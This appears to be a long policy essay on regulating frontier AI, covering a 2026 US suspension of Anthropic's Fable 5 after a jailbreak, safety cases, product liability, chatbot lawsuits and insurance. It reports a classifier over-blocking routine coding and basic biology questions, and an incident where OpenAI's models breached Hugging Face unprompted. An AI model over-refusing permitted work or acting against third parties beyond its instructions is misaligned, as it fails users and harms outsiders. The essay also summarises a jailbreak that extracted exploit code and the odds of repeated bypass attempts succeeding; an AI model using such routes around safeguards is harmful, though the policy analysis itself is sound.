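Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal bases. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

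The letter gave no details of the danger. The letter's immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Under SB 53, Anthropic would probably not have had to report this finding to California, because it had caused no injury and the model hadn't deceived its developer.

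Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

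### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not explain it. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

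The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The company also started a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would cover how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, for how many tasks, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to find.

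*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. This made the approval explicitly conditional, which is what supporters of reopening want.

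The government imposed the controls citing the risk that foreign intelligence services might use the models. It lifted them after Anthropic improved a filter that applies to everyone, and none of the changes the company announced included a new check on users' nationality. That may be sensible, since a spy can lie about nationality, but it makes the original license requirement seem poorly matched to the danger.

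### Whether the risk fell

The Amazon technique became much less useful. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says, though, that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to detect them.

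The technique may never have added much risk. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and all eight could. An attacker who lost access to Fable could have used one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The company also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that describes their view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown.

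The withdrawal also had drawbacks for safety. Defenders went at least two weeks without the best available tool for finding flaws in their own software. The digital rights group EFF objected that the government left models with similar offensive abilities unrestricted. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more routine coding work. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, describes users who found coding more restricted and got no answers to basic biology questions.

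The new classifier probably reduced the risk from Fable 5 slightly. The reporting channels and the monitoring team could matter more because they apply to jailbreaks nobody has found yet, but they had no results when the models returned. It is unclear whether the reduction in risk outweighed the harm to defenders, since nobody has published a count of attacks or repaired vulnerabilities for those weeks. It is also unclear how much of the work Anthropic would have done anyway. It already had a policy of updating its classifiers as it learned about new jailbreaks, though the shutdown at least made this update urgent.

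### A power without a procedure

The episode had a clearer effect on another company's release. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer. Such a threat can make companies more careful, but it can also make them focus on pleasing officials. Some observers doubted that the government was judging Anthropic's model on safety alone, because the company had been in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department since February.

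The legal basis is also uncertain. Customers use Fable over the internet without receiving a copy, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The head of Commerce's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). By mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so developers couldn't work toward meeting it.

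Congress could replace this improvised power with a legal one. As of December 4, 2026, it had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
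- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It also has a liability clause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three is law. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Based on the evidence made public so far, that requirement would have prevented the June withdrawal. It would also prevent the government from acting on a serious flaw until a catastrophe was close, when many organizations might already depend on the model.

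The Center for American Progress suggests a middle course in which the president could temporarily restrict a model but would have to disclose the restriction, submit to court review and perhaps let Congress overrule it. A temporary order seems better suited to AI than requiring proof in advance, because early evidence of a new jailbreak will nearly always be incomplete. The order should also expire unless the government produces evidence of the jailbreak.

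### Safety cases that change with the system

Much of the June dispute was about whether one jailbreak undermined the whole argument for releasing Fable. A safety case can settle that kind of question beforehand if the developer keeps it up to date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can break the case's main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so that reviewers can check them separately.

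For an invented model, the main claim might be that it gives attackers no significant help. The developer could support it with three smaller claims, each with a condition for reopening it:

| Claim | Evidence | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stop 99% of known attacks | Weekly automated tests | The rate falls below 99% |
| Staff catch repeat attackers within a day | Account records | The average exceeds 24 hours |
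| Successful attacks yield nothing that weaker public models can't provide | Comparison with those models | Testers find one that does |

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets past the filters half the time. The first claim has failed, so the developer must repair the filters by an agreed deadline. The model can stay on sale in the meantime if the third claim still holds. If the third claim fails too, the regulator has grounds, under a standard set in advance, to restrict the model at once.

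Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows for a year of improvements, so it effectively has an expiry date. Lee and colleagues go further and propose connecting a case's claims to live measurements, so that new test results update the case automatically. A government body or an accredited outsider would check the case, and a registry would keep each version. This would help a company that builds its product on somebody else's model, because the owner may change the model without notice and invalidate the company's old tests.

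The example used to illustrate the approach is a government system that evaluates bids for contracts, which is very different from a frontier model. Live measurements also reveal little about rare catastrophes, and reviewers who come to trust them may stop asking about anything the measurements don't cover. Feakins and colleagues' warning about "paper safety" applies as much to an automatically updated document as to a printed one.

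### Reports without repairs

An approval that can be reopened makes a system safer only if somebody then changes the system, and the earlier stages produce only documents. A developer could meet every deadline in the EU Code, review its framework annually in California and pass an audit in Illinois without installing any better safeguards. The reports also take up time that safety engineers could spend on repairs.

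French nuclear reviews avoid this by ending with a list of work and deadlines. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring the developer to name the largest remaining weakness in each report and either set a date for fixing it or give a reason to leave it alone. The developer would have to begin the next report by saying whether it met that date. Repeating last year's tests on the repaired model would show whether the repair worked.

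The threat of withdrawal can make developers report less honestly. A developer that expects to lose weeks of sales over a report has a reason to investigate less, or to classify an incident as minor. It may also be less willing to let outsiders test its models. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. Penalizing developers more for concealing a flaw than for having one would help more, provided the regulator has some chance of discovering the concealment. Researchers at other companies can provide that chance, as Amazon's did, and so can evaluators with access to a version of the model that has few safeguards.

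### When customers depend on the model

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable. Some customers were badly inconvenienced, but few could have rebuilt their businesses around it in that time, and most could return to an older model. A regulator would find it harder to decide what to do about a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

Suppose a flaw in an approved model causes $2 million of expected harm a day. Soon after release, withdrawing the model would cost users $500,000 a day, so the regulator can easily justify it. Two years later, wider use has raised the expected harm to $6 million a day, but users have built the model into so much of their work that withdrawing it would cost them $20 million a day. The model has become more dangerous, but the regulator is less likely to withdraw it. A developer that expects this has less reason to fear losing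 its approval and a strong reason to gain customers quickly.

Regulators can credibly threaten smaller sanctions for longer than they can threaten withdrawal. A regulator could stop the developer from adding customers, make it switch off the dangerous function, or make it send certain requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does. It could also require developers to keep an older approved version ready, and require hospitals and other critical users to practice switching to it. Both steps cost money, but they would make a later withdrawal less disruptive.

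The mesh case is a closer comparison than Fable for downloadable models. The FDA could stop the last two manufacturers from selling more mesh, but many women already had the implants, and removing them could require difficult surgery. Similarly, people can keep using their private copies of a downloadable model after it is withdrawn.

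## The case for liability and insurance

A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to keep looking for flaws after the model passes an approval test, even if no regulator asks about them. Any repair that costs less than the harm it prevents saves the developer money.

Liability also removes the need to decide in advance how safe a model should be. The developer chooses what to fix, and courts deal only with harm that has already happened. But this works only if victims sue and win often enough, and if the developer can afford to pay them.

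### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a company pays for an injury only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand turned this test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and sank. If *P* is the probability of an accident, *L* is the loss it would cause and *B* is the burden of preventing it, the owner is negligent when it skips a precaution for which:

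*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a court applying the formula should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. ALARP is stricter because it requires a precaution even when it costs somewhat more than that harm.

Hand also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a barge of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court found the tugs unfit for the voyage because radios were cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

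Following common practice is therefore not a complete defense against a negligence claim. If one developer shows that a cheap new filter stops most jailbreaks, its rivals can't justify going without it just because no other developer uses it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that because US courts ask what practice is reasonable, voluntary guidance from a government standards body can affect a verdict in a frontier AI case even though no law requires developers to follow it. Courts generally treat falling below common practice as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication.

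Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even if it took every precaution a court would expect. Under a negligence rule, that company would owe nothing. The two rules still often lead companies to take the same precautions.

### What a $3 million fix is worth

Take an invented model that causes $10 million of expected harm a year. A fix costing $3 million a year would cut that to $4 million. Whether the developer makes the fix depends on how much of the harm it pays for:

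| Share of harm the developer pays for | Yearly cost without the fix | Yearly cost with the fix | Makes the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10 million | $3 million + $4 million = $7 million | Yes |
| None, because approval shields it | $0 | $3 million | No |
| A fifth | $2 million | $3 million + $0.8 million = $3.8 million | No |

The fix prevents $6 million of harm, but a developer that pays for a fifth of the harm saves only $1.2 million by making the fix. It would be profitable only if the developer had to pay for more than half of the harm.

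A fifth may be optimistic. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared New York hospital records from 1984 with legal claims and found that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. People harmed by an AI model may find it even harder to sue, because someone who loses money to a scam, for example, will rarely learn which model wrote the messages.

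Courts could in principle make up the difference by multiplying damages. If victims recover a fifth of their losses on average, awards five times as large would restore the incentive. US courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but normally only for conduct much worse than carelessness.

The fix passes Hand's test easily, since it costs half as much as the harm it prevents. Suppose that after making it, the developer's engineers could discover a second fix that costs $1 million a year and cuts the remaining annual harm from $4 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would gain $1 million a year from discovering it. A developer liable only for negligence would gain little, because a plaintiff can hardly blame it for leaving out a fix nobody has invented. Strict liability therefore gives a developer more reason to keep improving a model that already meets the expected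 standard. It also makes growth expensive, since a developer whose model causes 150 failures a year instead of 100 has to pay for the extra 50.

### Who should pay for misuse

Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main rule because much of a model's benefit goes to people who never pay the developer.

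Suppose a user asks for code that could help attack or defend a network. A strictly liable developer pays if the user attacks somebody, but collects almost nothing extra if the code protects a hospital, so it has a strong incentive to refuse. Weil answers that governments should subsidize beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's calculation about this particular request, and that nobody could run a subsidy precise enough to do so.

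One compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that attacks power grids by itself might, but the answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. Courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it becomes common.

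A legislature could settle the matter by statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. According to the institute's summary, injured people would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and developers could not force them into arbitration or rely on liability waivers.

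Ramakrishnan would also let an injured person reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This seems like a good rule for the common harms that developers can observe and reduce. It avoids much of the problem with strict liability for misuse, since a developer gives up little of value by stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

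### When approval ends liability

The middle row of the table describes a real legal possibility. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the patient couldn't sue under state law over the catheter's design or label, because Congress had barred states from adding to the FDA's safety requirements for such devices. A patient could still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules.

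*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but didn't forbid the method. Congress had not passed a general bar on state suits over drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court upheld a jury's award of more than $6 million, reasoning that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times."

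After approval, Medtronic didn't have to pay patients for harm that a better design would have prevented, although it still had to worry about its reputation and the FDA. Wyeth could lose another lawsuit each time it learned of an injury and left the label unchanged. Liability also depends on whether the manufacturer has the power to make changes. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that patients couldn't sue generic drug manufacturers for failing to improve their labels, because those manufacturers must copy the brand-name label.

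The majority in *Riegel* made the serious argument that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, whereas the FDA is supposed to weigh both. This argument is stronger when the regulator has studied the product closely and keeps reviewing new evidence. Nobody has reviewed a frontier model that thoroughly, and the developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, much as Wyeth could change its label.

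Some proposals would move AI liability law closer to *Riegel*. The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect developers from certain lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. In return, developers would have to disclose information about training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat. The protection wouldn't cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Disclosure may help a doctor use a product carefully, but a developer that has disclosed a known flaw would have less reason to fix it.

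### What happened when liability changed

Economists have studied what happens when a change in the law gives companies more or less liability, and their results point in different directions.

The cleanest experiment began in 1994, when Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to compare accidents before and after the change. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% for planes whose manufacturers were no longer liable. Owners who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

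That is evidence that more liability does not always mean fewer accidents. But it mostly concerns how owners behave, since a manufacturer can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago. A developer that hosts its own model has far more control over it after release, and its users have less control than plane owners do.

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) compares US states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000 with states that didn't. It estimates that the limits together led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because safety products and medical care became cheaper, although one type of reform was associated with more deaths. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways that affect accidents, so the estimate is less convincing than the aircraft study.

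Evidence from hospitals, by contrast, suggests that liability helps prevent injuries. Five states capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable injuries to patients gradually became more common there than in comparison states. A hospital can change its procedures every day, and in that respect it resembles a hosted AI model.

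Liability also affects how much companies invent. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among US manufacturers, average liability costs were associated with 15% more research spending relative to sales, but very high costs were associated with less. The study measured research and new products, but not how many of those products were safer.

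Very high liability can also fall on the wrong company. After a manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued the firms that had supplied its plastics, and several suppliers stopped selling to implant manufacturers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Similar suits against companies that supply chips or data to AI developers might reduce AI development without making any model safer.

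Liability seems most likely to improve a product when the company that pays damages can also change the product. That is a reason to apply liability to hosted models, though no study has yet measured its effect on them.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has rewritten its law on defective products to account for this kind of continuing control. *Directive 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985, when manufacturers usually had no control over a product after they sold it.

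The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or on the company's servers. A victim has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be right.

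A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defense if the product is still under its control and the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive therefore makes companies pay for some of the injuries that an update would have prevented, though it doesn't order them to issue updates.

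Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under the 1985 rules, a court looked at what was discoverable when the product went on sale. Now it must also consider what was discoverable later, while the manufacturer still controlled the product.

Suppose a developer releases a medical chatbot in January 2027. A year later, researchers publish evidence that it recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug when users describe their symptoms in a certain order. The developer doesn't fix the flaw, and in June a patient is poisoned. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could have found the flaw at release, even if that is true, because by June the flaw was discoverable and the developer still controlled the chatbot. EU countries can also remove this defense for particular kinds of product.

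A company might put off a repair for fear that a court would treat it as an admission. The directive reduces this problem by providing that a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update appears later. A similar rule in US federal courts generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, so a company whose network an AI agent breaks into will usually need another legal basis for a claim. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. Products marketed before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, which is another form of grandfathering. A substantial modification can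 bring an old product under the new rules, so a developer might prefer making small repairs to an old model to rebuilding it thoroughly.

The Commission had planned a second law to make it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for such a law. Recent incidents have raised the question of who pays when an agent causes harm during testing, before it is on the market. The new directive probably won't help much in that case, since it applies to products that have been put on the market.

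### The lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, most of the important cases so far concern chatbots that allegedly contributed to a death. In one, the parents of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies settled with several families in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

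The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, the company says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that California has since consolidated the suits over ChatGPT in one court.

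Several legal questions remain open. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes two defenses that developers raise, free speech and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers, however, come from the company's own model.

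Causation may be the hardest question, because a plaintiff has to show that a different design would probably have prevented the death, and a person in crisis has usually been affected by many things besides a chatbot. The question is harder still when the user hurts somebody else. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

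The number of cases grew quickly in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count separate suits by eight state attorneys general and five private complaints in a single week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Developers have changed their chatbots while such suits were pending, though they also faced other pressures.

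These suits concern harms with an identifiable victim and, often, a saved conversation. That makes liability more workable for them than for a cyberattack in which the attacker used several models and deleted the records. A case can still take years, and the developer may have retired the model by the time a court rules, in which case the ruling matters mainly for later models.

### The FTC and Congress

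A government agency can act when individual victims don't know they have a claim. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

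The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act against a developer that promised safeguards and didn't maintain them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models. The FTC hasn't announced a settlement, but its privacy settlements have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments, so a settlement here could impose continuing duties that weren't part of any approval.

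Congress is considering broader changes. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this liability regime ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The regime seems suited to incidents like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, where the victim had no contract with the developer and no user had asked for the attack. It seems less suited to cases where a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, because the model then does what its user intended.

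In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the draft's sponsors also call for civil penalties and describe their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. If Congress adopts federal safety standards, it should state whether meeting them protects a developer from lawsuits. Otherwise courts may spend years deciding whether approval protects an AI developer, as it protected Medtronic in the catheter case, or leaves it open to lawsuits, as it left Wyeth in the drug case.

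Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers and, in some circumstances, the businesses that deploy their systems. It would also restrict contracts that unfairly limit a developer's liability. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would go further by canceling contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers. Without such a rule, a developer could leave a small company to pay for a flaw that only the developer can repair.

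OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules supports liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but doesn't define the standard for that liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet.

### How nuclear operators watch one another

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. This can work even when the law requires no further safety measures. The US nuclear industry is probably the best example.

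After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Because the utilities own NEIL, they all lose money when one of them has a bad accident.

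About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other operators to spend a couple of weeks at a plant. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice and gives it a grade. INPO presents the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a poor result is embarrassing. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

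INPO and NEIL each supply something the other lacks. INPO's inspectors know how to run a reactor but have no legal power over its owner. NEIL can charge the owner more for insurance after a bad grade, and it gets a detailed safety assessment from people who do the same work as the plant's staff. INPO grades plants against best practice, which improves as the plants do, so an operator can't keep earning a top grade by repeating what it did ten years ago.

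Joseph Rees tells the history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), including the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained about poor management there for years, with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put its case to the company's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure and insurance evidently worked better when a regulator backed them.

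In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. These are large improvements, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, so it is unclear how much INPO and NEIL contributed.

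AI developers would find this harder to copy. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and lost little by sharing what they learned, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. An inspector from OpenAI would see things at Anthropic that Anthropic wants to keep secret. Nuclear operators are also eager to buy insurance because an accident destroys their own plant, but an AI model can still work perfectly after causing enormous harm to others.

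### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI, but mostly for limited and measurable failures. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay a business's legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses how well the tool works. If a chatbot's accuracy later falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. This comes close to insuring against backsliding, and it gives the insurer a reason to measure the tool again.

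Another company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance for AI agents to a safety standard called AIUC-1. A business has to pass an independent audit and have its agent retested at least every three months. The standard changes several times a year as new attacks appear. This combines several mechanisms from the earlier proposals, since the requirement rises and the certificate expires. But the company wrote AIUC-1 mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, so a frontier developer could ignore it.

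Other insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer exclude injuries, property damage and defamation connected with generative AI from a business's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes.

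An exclusion can encourage caution, because the business bears the loss. But an uninsured business has no insurer asking about its safeguards, and a small one may go bankrupt if something goes wrong.

Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one flaw could injure customers of all of them on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Either amount is much smaller than the harm described in frontier safety policies.

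Insurers may also be worse at reducing risk than the nuclear example suggests. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often lack the data to tell which precautions work, and that an insurer that pays to find out can't stop its competitors from using the results. If a premium doesn't depend on a developer's safeguards, insurance gives the developer less reason to prevent harm, because the insurer pays for most of it.

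### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, or 1% of that. A $100 million fix that halved the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $10 million, so it wouldn't make the fix even under strict liability. Liability creates no incentive to prevent human extinction, since there would be no court to sue in.

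Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. For US nuclear plants, the Price-Anderson Act supplements insurance with a pool. Each reactor's owner buys $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI developers would cover a larger share of a disaster than one insurer could, and would give each developer a reason to care whether its rivals were reckless.

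If ten developers each promised $10 billion to a pool, it would still cover only 0.5% of the $20 trillion. The pool's main benefit would be that developers would monitor one another, though they might use that scrutiny to keep out new competitors.

Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. In the example, the developer avoids paying for $1.98 billion of the $2 billion in harm expected each year. If the same weakness also causes one minor incident a year, a court could add $1.98 billion to the damages for each incident. A fix that halved both risks would then save the developer about $1 billion a year, so it would be willing to spend $100 million on the fix.

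This would restore the incentive without waiting for a disaster. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the damages ten times too high or too low. Some catastrophes may also happen without any minor incidents first. And a developer facing a $2 billion penalty for a small incident would have a very strong reason to conceal it.

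Ramakrishnan considers this last problem serious even at ordinary levels of liability. A developer that investigates a new danger creates documents that plaintiffs can use against it, while one that never investigates may be able to argue that it couldn't have known. Because society depends on developers to discover most of these dangers, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate and reduce them before anyone is hurt.

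Liability could still cover the harms a developer can afford to pay for, alongside such oversight. US nuclear law has a similar division. Congress decides who pays for damage beyond about $16 billion, and the country relies mainly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prevent an accident that large.

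## The case for developers' own commitments

A developer usually becomes liable only after somebody is hurt. It could have acted much earlier, because it sees how people use its model, learns which attacks nearly worked, and can often change a filter the same day. Supporters of voluntary commitments think this knowledge improves safety more than outsiders' rules do, provided the developer wants to use it.

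Developers have some reasons to keep making their systems safer after approval. Business customers avoid a supplier whose model leaks their files. Some researchers choose employers based on how seriously they take safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic that month. A company with a good safety record may also persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary.

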